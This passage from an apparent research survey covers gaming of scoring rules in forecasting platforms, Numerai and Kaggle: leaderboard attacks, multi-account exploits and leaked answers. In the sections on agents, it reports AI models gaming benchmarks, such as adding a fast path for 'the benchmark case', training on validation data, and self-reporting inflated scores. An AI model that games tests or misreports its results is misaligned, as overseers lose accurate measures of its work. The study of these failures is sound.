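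CSET-Foretell removed that incentive by comparing each forecaster with the crowd and adding up the differences, but this created an incentive to copy the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 80%. Whatever happens, one gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 and the other 0.64, an average of 0.34. A newcomer who knows nothing about the question can enter their average forecast, 50%, and get a penalty of 0.25, which beats the average penalty by 0.09. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's average never does worse than the average forecaster, so anyone who wants a high total should copy it on every question they have no view about. The crowd's forecast then reacts more slowly to news, because the copiers rarely update their forecasts.

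Metaculus had a similar problem. Its points system generally deducted points only from forecasters who were both confident and wrong, so answering more questions nearly always helped. Lawsen or Sempere (the paper doesn't specify which), a top-50 forecaster there, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd's median on every question. They also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked users had been less accurate per question than the crowd. The leaderboard measured a mixture of accuracy and diligence. That may suit a volunteer site, and Sempere and Lawsen concede that newcomers who start from the crowd's view and adjust it slightly may do no harm.

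Prizes for beating other people also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. When Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, the first round drew few comments, and the organisers then required each participant to publish at least three. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, particularly in tournaments with prize money, because they had realised that not sharing was better for them. The site's ten leading forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. It is hard to say how much competition reduces commenting without figures from a site that has no ranking.

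Metaculus later replaced its points with two scores. A Peer score compares a forecaster with others on the same question, and a Baseline score compares the forecaster with chance. The leaderboards average Peer scores across questions and sum Baseline scores. Metaculus described the new system as clearer and said it recognised both people who research a few questions deeply and people who answer many, but did not mention gaming. It also began to award medals for comments, based on how many of a person's comments other users had upvoted.

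By Sempere and Lawsen's reasoning, both new rankings keep some of the old incentives, since an average still rewards people for choosing the right questions and a sum still rewards volume. But someone who rises in the ranking by sum through volume alone will not rise in the ranking by average, so readers can spot this by comparing the two.

### Numerai before 2019

Numerai, an American hedge fund, has revised its rules far more often. It gives entrants anonymised stock-market data, combines their predictions into its Meta Model, and trades on the result. The target is the fund's return, and the proxy is whatever score determines an entrant's pay.

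In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a participant who joined in August 2016 recalls that Numerai ranked people by log loss and by how long they had held an "originality" title, which passed to anyone who submitted something more unusual. Numerai paid in bitcoin and entrants risked nothing, so some people opened many accounts and uploaded thousands of random predictions, hoping that a few would win. Numerai spent a lot of time hunting for linked accounts.

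Entrants could also fit their models to the test. Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017) complained in *Numeraire*, Numerai's white paper, that overfitting had become "intentional" because results on historical data decided who won. In response, Numerai abolished the leaderboard and the hidden historical data behind it, and began to pay people according to how well they predicted the following four weeks. Numerai argued in its announcement, reposted as *Numerai’s New Tournament to Crowdsource the Future of the Stock Market*, that nobody can tailor a model to results that do not exist yet.

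The other change was to let entrants bet on their own models. Numerai created a cryptocurrency, Numeraire (NMR), and held an auction in each round. Entrants chose how much NMR to stake and how much they would risk per dollar of winnings, a ratio called their confidence. If a model's log loss on new data was below 0.693, the score for answering 50% every time, its owner won dollars and kept the stake. Otherwise Numerai destroyed the stake. Numerai paid winners in order of confidence until the prize money was gone.

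An entrant should bid a confidence of c only if the model's chance of passing is at least c/(c + e), where e is the number of NMR that one dollar buys. FastML's *Revisiting Numerai* gives figures from a time when one NMR cost about $15, so e was 1/15. At a confidence of 0.1, a stake of 1 NMR would win $10 or lose $15, so the bet is worthwhile only if the model has at least a 60% chance of passing. Someone who uploads random predictions would expect to lose money on this bet.

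However, a stake in the auction paid the same whether the model barely passed or did very well, so the auction did not reward accurate probabilities. An entrant with a slightly useful model could therefore improve the model's chance of passing by moving every forecast closer to 50%, much like the hedging that Monroe and colleagues describe.

By September 2017 an entry also had to pass three checks before it could earn anything, and FastML describes how people adapted to them:

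- **Originality.** An entry had to differ enough from every earlier one in the round, with a correlation below 0.95. Simple models all gave similar answers and took about ten seconds to fit, so entrants raced to download the data at midnight and submit first.
- **Consistency.** An entry had to beat 0.693 in most of 12 past periods. A basic model managed only seven. But Numerai had published the answers for those periods, so people could pass by training on them.
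- **Concordance.** To discourage that shortcut, Numerai tested whether an entry's predictions looked alike on the data with published answers and on the data without them.

Numerai had added one check to protect another. When it released the code for all three checks, it admitted they were "imperfect, and sometimes gameable" but argued that secrecy would not stop determined cheats. It also offered bounties for improvements.

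In July 2019 Numerai replaced this system with a score based on the correlation between an entrant's predictions and the results, and introduced new data and a new prediction target. This looks like ordinary redesign. Log loss had lasted three years at most, and some participants remember being scored by another measure for part of that time. In a blog post, *Numerai changes (June 30, 2019)* (2019), a participant complained that Numerai gave two weeks' notice and that newcomers feared their work had been wasted. Frequent changes give both cheats and honest entrants less time to learn a rule.

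### The leaderboard bonus

From about November 2019, Numerai paid a bonus to staked models that ranked in roughly the top 300, in addition to the NMR they earned or lost according to their correlation scores. Low-ranked models faced no matching penalty for their rank.

Entrants could exploit that gap by submitting two opposite models with equal stakes. One model's gain on correlation is the other's loss, so the pair risks nothing. If the predictions are extreme enough, one of the two will rank very high and collect the bonus. This is similar to using two entries to back both sides of a basketball game, as described above, except that here it pays real money each time.

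Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes a version of the exploit that used three accounts, Madmin, Madmax and The_Guy. Each began with 40 NMR in October 2019, and their three scores added up to zero in every round. Madmin led the leaderboard while the other two ranked outside the top 300. In under six months, the accounts' combined total grew from 120 NMR to 222.

Numerai first announced that it would ban all three accounts and cancel their earnings, but then only barred them from the bonus. It had noticed that their owner never evened out the stakes. By the end, Madmin held 167 of the 222 NMR, so the accounts no longer cancelled each other out and the owner was taking a real risk on Madmin. Some of the 85% gain may therefore have come from luck rather than the bonus. Numerai also decided that it was responsible for designing a rule nobody could exploit, and that entrants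 should not have to guess which strategies were allowed.

Entrants adapted about as fast as possible, opening the accounts around the time the bonus began. They didn't have to discover the method, because the blogger who complained about the short notice in June 2019 had already mentioned attacks of this type months before the bonus existed. The rule lasted about ten months, until 9 September 2020, because the organiser needed time to find proof and then gave entrants notice.

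Other people collected the bonus more simply, by submitting the example model that Numerai supplied with its data. The same blogger reports in *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020) that this model consistently ranked in the top 100. In another thread, *Alternative payout when negative MMC but positive CORR*, a participant reports that a few people with large stakes had replaced their original models with the example model or slight variations on it after losing money for a couple of rounds. The fund gained nothing from paying for these copies, even though their scores were genuine, because it already had the example model.

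### Paying for what an entry adds

Numerai responded with meta-model contribution (MMC), and from 31 May 2020 entrants could choose it instead of correlation. To calculate MMC, Numerai combined the predictions of a random two-thirds of stakers, measured how well the combination did, then removed one entrant's predictions and measured again. The entrant's MMC was the average difference over 20 repetitions, scaled up by the number of stakers.

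Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* says the new score, MMC, would make payments steadier, pay more to the entrants who helped most, and resist exploits. Numerai calculated that 84 of the top 100 entrants would have earned more under MMC, but only 37 of those ranked between 200 and 300. Those figures come from predictions made before MMC affected anyone's pay, so they cannot show how well the score would work once entrants tried to maximize it.

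A later version of MMC is easier to follow. It strips out the part of an entry that the Meta Model already contains and measures how well the rest predicts the results. If all the predictions and results have the same scale, then

MMC = (entry's correlation with results) − (entry's correlation with Meta Model) × (Meta Model's correlation with results).

Suppose the Meta Model has a correlation of 0.03 with the results. A near-copy that has a correlation of 0.03 with the results and 0.9 with the Meta Model has an MMC of 0.003. A less accurate but more original entry, with a correlation of 0.02 with the results and 0.3 with the Meta Model, has an MMC of 0.011. The original entry would earn a third less than the copy if payouts depended on correlation with the results alone, but it earns nearly four times as much under MMC.

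MMC lasted about 22 months in its first form. In April 2022 Numerai replaced it with "true contribution", which estimates how much the fund's return would change if an entrant's stake grew slightly. Numerai's *True Contribution Details* explains that a program turns the Meta Model's predictions into a portfolio before the fund trades, and limits how heavily the portfolio can depend on any single feature of the data. A model that depended on one feature could score well for a while and earn a lot, even though the program discarded most of what it contributed. Numerai also compared its existing scores with true contribution over 29 past rounds. Correlation looked useful by itself, but added little once the analysis included the other measures.

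Of the metrics Numerai had paid on, true contribution was the closest to its target, but it lasted only about 21 months. It depended on the settings of the portfolio program, which the company occasionally changed, and entrants could not calculate it themselves. It was also optional, and in *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* (2023), Numerai complained that many large stakers had chosen to be paid on correlation while their true contribution was persistently negative. Stakes had returned 30.65% on average over a year in which the Meta Model and the fund had done poorly.

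Numerai had a motive to overstate the problem because it wanted to pay less, but a participant's calculation in the same thread supports its account. Of the 50 largest stakes, 33 belonged to entrants with below-average results over the previous year. Those 33 controlled 48.7% of the Meta Model, while the other 17 controlled 14.7%. Numerai relied on stakes to shift weight towards good models, and on these figures the shift was very slow.

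Numerai planned to pay on MMC alone. Participants warned that people would retrain their models every round to predict what others had missed, and that the Meta Model might drift without an anchor. The rule that took effect on 2 January 2024 instead paid 0.5 × correlation + 2 × MMC, and entrants could not choose a different measure. Numerai explained that MMC was more stable than true contribution, that entrants could compute it, and that the fund had performed most steadily when it paid on MMC. One participant had seen an advantage in a score that entrants could not test their models against, because they could not overfit to it.

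| Date | Change at Numerai | Life of the old rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Historical test data replaced by live results | Unclear | Deliberate overfitting |
| July 2019 | Correlation score introduced | Up to 3 years | Redesign |
| May 2020 | MMC offered as an alternative to correlation | 10 months | Steadier pay, originality, fewer exploits |
| September 2020 | Leaderboard bonus ended | 10 months | Opposite entries |
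| April 2022 | MMC replaced by true contribution | 22 months | Pay for predictions the fund could not use |
| January 2024 | Fixed mix of correlation and MMC | 21 months | Stakers paid while harming the Meta Model; unstable score |
| January 2026 | New target, heavier weights | 2 years | Redesign |
| Summer 2026 | Results measured over 60 days, not 20 | About 8 months | Redesign |
| November 2026 | Scores adjusted for common features | About 10 weeks | None given |

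Only the changes of 2017 and September 2020 were clearly responses to gaming. In 2022 and 2024 Numerai was reacting to people who earned money within the rules without helping the fund. The lifetimes in the table are upper limits on how long each rule worked well, since a company may take months to notice a problem. If a rule was replaced for other reasons, its lifetime is weak evidence of how long it worked well.

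### The rules of 2026

On 1 January, Numerai (2026) raised the weight on correlation to 0.75 and the weight on MMC to 2.25, and changed the measure of stock returns that entrants had to predict. In the summer it began scoring predictions on results over 60 trading days, so entrants now wait about 12 weeks for a final score, although they see provisional scores daily.

Since 6 November the formula has been 8 × correlation + 32 × MMC, with both scores calculated after removing the influence of common features. This responds to the 2022 complaint that models could earn money from features that the portfolio program would not let the fund rely on. According to Numerai's *Staking*, an entrant can now gain up to 200% of a stake in a round but lose no more than 100%.

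Those unequal limits reopen a small part of the old loophole. Opposite entries with equal stakes still cancel out in most rounds, but if one earns 140%, the other loses only 100%, and the owner keeps the difference. This should be rare because it requires an unusually large score. Under the previous rule, gains and losses both stopped at 100%, so the pair could never make a profit.

Numerai also scheduled a penalty, from 14 November, for models whose predictions change a lot between rounds. It measures the average change, or "churn", against up to five recent entries, and multiplies any winnings by

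2/(1 + exp(10 × (churn − 0.1))),

or by 1 if churn is below 0.1. A model with a churn of 0.2 keeps about 54% of its winnings, and one with 0.3 keeps about 24%. A new model with no history counts as having a churn of 1 and keeps almost nothing, so opening fresh accounts no longer pays quickly. The documentation, in Numerai's *Scoring*, does not give a motive. Lower trading costs are a plausible one, since a fund that follows unstable predictions has to buy and sell more. The penalty also discourages the constant retraining that participants had predicted in 2023.

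Numerai made retraining easier in 2026 by releasing tools that let AI agents build, test and submit models. This could shorten the time entrants need to adapt to each new formula.

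## Repeated submissions to Kaggle's public leaderboards

The basketball contest is unusual for Kaggle because nobody knows the answers when entries close. In most Kaggle competitions the answers already exist. Contestants get a training set with answers and a test set without them, and each submission is a list of predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle randomly splits the test cases into two parts. One part, typically about 30% of the cases, determines the public leaderboard, which everyone can see during the competition. The other determines the private leaderboard, which Kaggle publishes at the end and uses to pick the winners. Contestants are not supposed to know which cases are in which part.

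Both parts are *holdouts*, meaning test data whose answers the contestants cannot see. But Kaggle reports a public score after every submission, and contestants can learn a little about the public answers from each score. Suppose the score is accuracy, the answers are all yes or no, and 10,000 cases are public. If a contestant changes one prediction and resubmits, the score will change by 0.01 percentage points if that case is public, and the contestant can infer the answer from whether the score rises or falls. If the score stays the same, the case is private. Learning the answers one at a time would take thousands of submissions, and Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit. It also rounds the scores, but only to five or six digits, so a change of this size is still visible.

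### A majority vote of random guesses

A faster method, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt demonstrated, extracts information about all the public answers at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse it formally. The contestant does the following:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each case, submit whichever answer most of the kept lists give.

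With 10,000 public cases, random lists score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lists that beat 50% average about 50.4%. Each of these is only slightly better than chance on the public cases, but a vote among many of them is right more often than any one, so the final list does well on those cases. The public scores contain no information about the private cases, so the vote is still right only half the time on those.

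Some inflation occurs even without an attack. If a contestant plans k models in advance, submits them all and keeps the best, luck will inflate the winner's public score by about √((log k)/n), where n is the number of public cases. The majority vote inflates it by about √(k/n). For n = 10,000 and k = 100, these come to roughly 2 and 10 percentage points, ignoring constants. With the constants included, the two methods are close after 100 submissions and then move far apart. These are the expected accuracies for purely random guesses with 10,000 public cases:

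| Submissions | Best single list, public | Majority vote, public | Majority vote, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71.4% | 50% |

Hardt illustrated the attack on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle competition with $3 million in prizes. The answers were numbers, so Hardt started with two sets of predictions and tossed a coin for each case to choose between them. The attack kept the mixtures that scored better than the average of the two sets, then used a vote among them to choose the prediction for each case. Kaggle had not released the true answers, so Hardt simulated them from published information. In the simulation, the error fell from 0.462 to 0.452, which would have lifted a contestant from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard without any progress on the problem. This took about 700 submissions,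 and one real team had made 671. Reaching first place took many more. Hardt warned that the figures depended on how the answers were simulated.

### The Ladder

The attack needs a score for every random list. Blum and Hardt's remedy, an algorithm called the Ladder, withholds most of those scores. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. If a new submission beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the Ladder publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

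Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so with a one-point step the published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions a contestant makes. This limits the number of score histories a contestant could see, and therefore the number of possible submissions, since each one can depend only on that history. Standard statistics can then bound how much luck could inflate any of their scores. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the published score is very likely to stay within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best submission's true score, whatever the contestant does.

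For 10,000 public cases, again ignoring constants, the guaranteed error is about 11 percentage points after 100 submissions and 12 after 10,000, while √(k/n) grows from 10 points to 100. The guarantee therefore helps little against a contestant who submits 100 times, but a lot against one who submits 10,000 times. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √((log k)/n), because luck alone produces that much.

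Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds its standard error. When they simulated the attack with 4,000 public cases, Kaggle's ordinary method reported a score much better than the true one, but the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce. Random lists seldom set a record, and each record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker soon runs out of useful lists.

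Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle. There was little for it to correct, since the leading submissions did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones. Although there was no sign of gaming, random error made the order of the leaders uncertain. When Blum and Hardt compared the ten best public submissions on the 8,400 private cases, the leader differed significantly from only two of the other nine.

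Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a way around the Ladder for a contestant who already knows some of the answers, perhaps because those cases are easy. The contestant first gets the easy cases wrong on purpose, which leaves room for improvement. Later submissions combine a new random guess on the hard cases with more correct answers on the easy ones, until the total sets a record and the Ladder publishes it. The contestant then subtracts the known contribution of the easy cases to get the score of the random guess.

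This attack yields only a limited number of scores, because the room for improvement eventually runs out. Those scores are still enough to prove that a leaderboard with n cases cannot guarantee an error much below n^(-1/3) if it publishes nearly exact scores. For 10,000 cases that is nearly 5 percentage points. Hardt therefore proposed adding random noise, which improves the guarantee to about n^(-0.4), or 2.5 points. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. With 10,000 cases this would be 3 points, enough to hide the differences between closely matched entries.

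A contestant can also weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as much. Blum and Hardt had anticipated the problem and suggested running one copy of the Ladder for each position in the ranking instead of one for each team.

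### Scores that give away the answers

Log loss can reveal much more about the correct answers than accuracy can, because the penalty depends on the probability that the contestant gave to each correct answer. A contestant can choose unusual probabilities for a few cases so that every possible combination of answers produces a different score. An exact score then identifies the correct combination, and the contestant can move on to the next few cases.

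Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used leaderboard scores to work out the test answers in a competition to classify cervical scans, which offered $100,000 in prizes. In the first stage, Kaggle scored every submission on all 512 test cases and allowed five submissions a day. Whitehill recovered all 512 answers in fewer than 100 submissions, or about three weeks at that rate, and got a perfect score and 4th place out of 848 without training a model.

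The final ranking used a test set about four times as large. Whitehill assigned equal probabilities to every category for the new cases and fell to 225th. The entry used no model but still beat 623 others, because the final test set included the 512 cases from the first stage. Whitehill concluded that organisers should judge contestants only on cases that have never contributed to a published score.

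### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

These attacks show how much a determined contestant could inflate a public score. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured how much inflation occurred in practice. They compared the public and private scores of every submission to 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Contestants received no feedback on the private cases until the end, so if their models had overfitted to the public cases, by picking up quirks of those cases, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

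Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Public and private accuracy rose together in all but one of them. The average gap was usually within two percentage points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. They then looked separately at the top tenth of submissions by public score, which had the most opportunity to adapt. The gaps there were more varied but typically below one point. These are the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions:

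| Competition | Submissions | Public cases | Private cases | Public score of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Close to private |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point too low |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Close to private |

The speech competition had more than seven times as many submissions as public cases. According to the formula √(k/n), a single attacker who made all of those submissions could have reached almost any public score. Yet the competition's leading submissions scored slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

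To test whether chance could explain the gaps, Roelofs and colleagues built a null model that assumes no overfitting. For each submission, they kept the total number of mistakes fixed, split the test cases at random into public and private parts, and calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance were the only cause, this probability would be below 5% for about 5% of submissions. In most of the four largest competitions, small probabilities were more common than that. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptation would produce.

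This is evidence of slight overfitting. The test sets were so large that even tiny gaps counted as statistically significant. In the insurance competition, for example, a gap of one point is about four standard errors. The null model also assumes that every submission gets its own random split, whereas all the submissions in a real competition share one. If many contestants use similar models, the same lucky split will help them all.

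Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps, but their test data were unusual. One had not split its cases properly at random. Another had about 4,000 test cases from only seven people, so the cases were far from independent. The other three had small test sets, one with only 90 public cases and the others with only 209 and 100 private cases. In these five competitions the gap was smaller among the very best submissions, which suggests that adaptation was not the main cause. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test cases.

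The other 86 competitions used different scores and showed a similar pattern, though the available data did not allow the same statistical tests. The comparison can detect only adaptation to the public cases, because a flaw that affects both parts of the test set, such as leaked answers, would raise both scores equally.

Contestants' ranks often change a lot when Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues point out that this can happen without overfitting, though contestants often take it as a sign of overfitting. If hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, small random differences can move them many places up or down.

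### Why overfitting was so mild

One reason is that Kaggle awards its prizes on the private ranking. A contestant who attacks the public leaderboard gains some temporary status but no money, and loses a useful guide to which models work. Another reason is that the formula √(k/n) assumes one person uses the feedback from all k submissions, whereas teams in the photo competition made only about nine each.

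Researchers have suggested several other reasons. Blum and Hardt point out that a contestant who reacts only to clear improvements over their previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises three more. Contestants' models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions may amount to far fewer distinct ones. When each case has many possible answers, random guesses are rarely right, which makes the majority vote less effective. Contestants may also react mainly to recent results, and so fail to combine the information from all their scores.

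Bertran and colleagues tested a further explanation, that successful methods are short to describe. A short description can capture few of the quirks of thousands of test cases. The researchers used AI agents because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of earlier results. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, developed models for eight datasets and checked them up to several hundred times against a validation set, a holdout that guides development. Scores on a separate holdout kept pace with the validation scores throughout.

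Another agent then summarised each successful method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent, given the summary and the training data but not the validation set, came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. Bertran and colleagues also repeated the search with a version of the Ladder that showed agents only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on the separate holdout as agents that saw full scores. An organiser could therefore withhold the full scores that attackers need without much hindering honest competitors, at least on tasks like these.

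The same agents did overfit when the researchers made it easy by giving them the validation data and telling them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For some tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of the 102 cases where the validation score improved, the new score was more than 10% better than the score on the separate holdout. Agents often produced this gap by training on the validation data, and the gains disappeared when fresh agents tried to reproduce them from short summaries.

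### Agents that submit at scale

AI agents can make far more attempts than people, and some early results suggested that this led to overfitting. On MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle competitions, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. But choosing by test score also favors entries that did well on the test partly by chance, so part of that difference would exist without any overfitting.

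*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation with an agent system built at Meta. Earlier agents had reported their own scores, sometimes with bugs that inflated them, and changing the data split could make a weak model look good. The Meta team used one fixed split, hid the answers from the agent, scored every model outside its control, and kept separate data for choosing the final entry. Performance then kept improving with longer searches. The average entry beat 81.5% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. The paper concludes that noisy evaluation had caused most of what looked like overfitting.

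Agents adapt much faster when the test covers only a few conditions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked three language models to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After each attempt, the model received its program's speed in a few configurations, and the system kept the program if its score improved. Of the 53 final programs that were at least 5% faster in those configurations, 16 showed no comparable gain in a configuration that had not been used for scoring. Two of the 16 had no room to improve there, so 14 programs, about a quarter of the 53, were real failures.

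No one had told the models to game the test. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7's fourth attempt added a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The final program ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured configurations but 10% slower in the new one. The models could exploit the few measured configurations because their programs could detect which one they were running in. Gallego proves that when programs can do this, inflation can grow as √(k/n), the same rate as in Hardt's attack.

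Leaderboards that report many scores for each submission are also easier to exploit. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the Ladder works because few submissions can set a record. If users can weight several tasks as they like, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one can reveal something new about the test data. For a fixed number of tasks, the test data needed for reliable scores grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches about log k, it grows with √k.

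Allouah and Duchi attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks with a method much like Hardt's. For each submission, they randomly chose which of two existing models would answer each question, and their final entry used a majority vote of the best combinations. They compared feedback that revealed only new records for the overall score with feedback that revealed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on one.

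| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| Large score errors (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Final entry falsely ranked first | 48.5% | 95.2% |

A final entry counted as a false winner if it came first on the attacked questions but not on a fresh set. No final entry came first on the fresh questions in any trial. When the leaderboard published only records, without requiring a minimum improvement, almost half the attacks still succeeded. Adding that requirement, as in the Ladder, helped. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% when the leaderboard published only overall records, but only to 66.8% when it published scores by task.

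Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development exploits this weakness. Three of their attacks used 32,768 submissions each, which would take 18 years at Kaggle's five a day. The attack on the fourth benchmark, LiveBench, used 2,048, which would take a little over a year, and produced a false winner 88% of the time.

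## Leaked answers in data science competitions

Attacks on a leaderboard are slow because each score reveals only a little about the hidden answers, but some contests give the answers away in the data itself. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines *leakage* as information about the quantity to be predicted that "should not be legitimately available". Packt's *Handling leakage*, part of a handbook for Kaggle contestants, suggests checking whether the information will still be available when someone uses the model.

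An extreme case arose in June 2026 on Zindi, a data competition site with many African contests. Entrants had to identify aquaculture ponds. One day after the start, when the leaderboard already showed a perfect score, *Critical Data Leakage* (BigZ, 2026) reported that the organisers seemed to have sorted the cases by answer before dividing them into training and test sets. The training file listed 570 "no" cases, then 393 "yes" cases. The hidden test answers appeared to follow the same order, because the input data changed from the top to the bottom of the test file in almost the same way as they changed between "no" and "yes" cases in the training file. An entrant could therefore rank every "yes" above every "no" without any model by submitting each row's number as its prediction.

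Unlike overfitting to the public cases, exploiting a leak usually raises the private score too, so it can win the prize. The score can rise immediately, because an entrant only has to find one leak and make one submission. *tsdataleaks* (2024), which introduces a program for finding leaks in forecasting data, points out that models built on a leak become inaccurate outside the contest. The organiser may have paid the winner before this inaccuracy appears.

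In some competitions, entrants can use what they learn from the public leaderboard to score better on the private one. For example, every row about the same customer may have the same answer, but the organiser splits the rows at random between the two leaderboards. An entrant who works out a customer's answer from the public score can then use it for that customer's private rows. Entrants did this in Kaggle's Red Hat and West Nile contests. Working out answers this way takes many submissions, so news of the leak does little damage if it comes just before the deadline.

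Even careful organisers leak answers by accident. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Kaggle staff, describes several cases. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their answers and left the timestamps on them. They also used less precise arithmetic for the artificial signals than for the telescope recordings, and the tiny difference was enough to tell the two apart. In other contests, medical images included circles drawn around worrying skin lesions.

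An overlap between the test set and other data is not always a leak. In *How is this not a target leakage?*, Abdallah_Abra (2026) noted that 3,526 of the 5,621 farmers in the test set of a 2026 Zindi contest about Kenyan farmers also appeared in a file of earlier records, which included their earlier outcomes. By Packt's test, this overlap is legitimate if the model's users will also have such records.

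### Santander's customer data, 2018

Santander, a Spanish bank, offered $60,000 in prizes on Kaggle for predicting the value of customers' transactions. It removed the column names and shuffled the columns and rows. The score was the typical error in the logarithm of the value, so lower was better.

Muir (2019), one of the entrants, recalls in the talk *Beating The Best* that one participant had scored 0.70 while hundreds of others had reached only 1.6 to 1.7. These scores mean that most of the leading entries were typically wrong by a factor of about five, and one by a factor of two. Other contestants concluded that there was a leak and protested. The organisers replied that they could not disclose "the extent of possible leakage" and that Santander had decided to continue the contest unchanged. Muir does not date the discovery or the reply.

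The leak came from how Santander built the file. Each row covered part of one customer's history, and the answer was the value two steps after the row ended. But some customers appeared more than once, at different points in their history. Suppose one row, in its proper order, reads 5, 0, 3, 8, and another reads 3, 8, 2, 6. The second row starts two steps later in the same history, so its last value, 6, is the answer to the first row. Shuffling hid this pattern, but entrants could restore the order by searching for rows whose values matched after a sideways shift. Muir used 7,837 recovered answers as extra training data, nearly twice the number of training cases Santander had supplied.

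In the final results of August 2018, at least a tenth of the 4,484 teams had beaten the early leader's once unmatched score of 0.70. CLIST lists scores of 0.53 in 36th place and 0.60 in 469th. Muir also found clusters of similar scores on the leaderboard that shifted as contestants published notebooks (programs that anyone can copy and run) and others adopted them.

Part of the discovery was legitimate, since a bank can put its own customers' past transactions in order. A standard combination of models had an error of 1.53 on the shuffled data. Muir's model had an error of 1.306 without looking up leaked answers, although it had benefited from training on recovered ones. Looking up the answers reduced the error to 0.518. Most of the improvement therefore came from later records, which the bank would not have when making a real prediction.

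### DRW's crypto contest, 2025

In 2025 DRW, a trading firm, ran a Kaggle contest to predict cryptocurrency prices minute by minute. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes. An entrant described the contest on the forum of fast.ai, an online course provider, in *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*. The thread gives this sequence of events:

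| When | What happened | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three weeks before the close | DRW voided every entry because of "malpractices" and released new data | Not given |
| Day after the close | The entrant posted on the forum | Entrant's best: 0.069. Best public notebook: about 0.95. Another 260 or so people: above 0.9 |
| Later | The highest scores had disappeared | Best: about 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and one of 0.95 accounts for about 90%. A model that predicts crypto prices without leaked answers is unlikely to come near a correlation of 0.95. G-Research, a trading firm that had run an earlier crypto contest on Kaggle, describes such markets as a "low signal, high noise world".

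The entrant suspected that people were using data from the future. Another contestant's project page, *DRW*, describes reconstructing the times of the test rows, which suggests that the company DRW had removed the times but left enough clues to recover them. Crypto prices are public, so anyone who knew the minute a row came from could in principle look up the prices that followed. If people were doing this, replacing the data would help only if the times of the new rows were harder to recover.

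The leak also spread to people who did not need to understand it. The best public notebook combined earlier submissions, so anyone could copy it and join the leaders. At least 260 people had scored above 0.9 within three weeks of the new data, whereas Hardt's majority vote would need thousands of submissions for a much smaller gain.

Forum members took a later post by the organisers to mean that DRW had deleted the implausible scores. A score of 0.95 was easy to spot, but an entrant who used the leak sparingly and stopped at 0.15 would have been much harder to catch.

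### Whether to use a known leak

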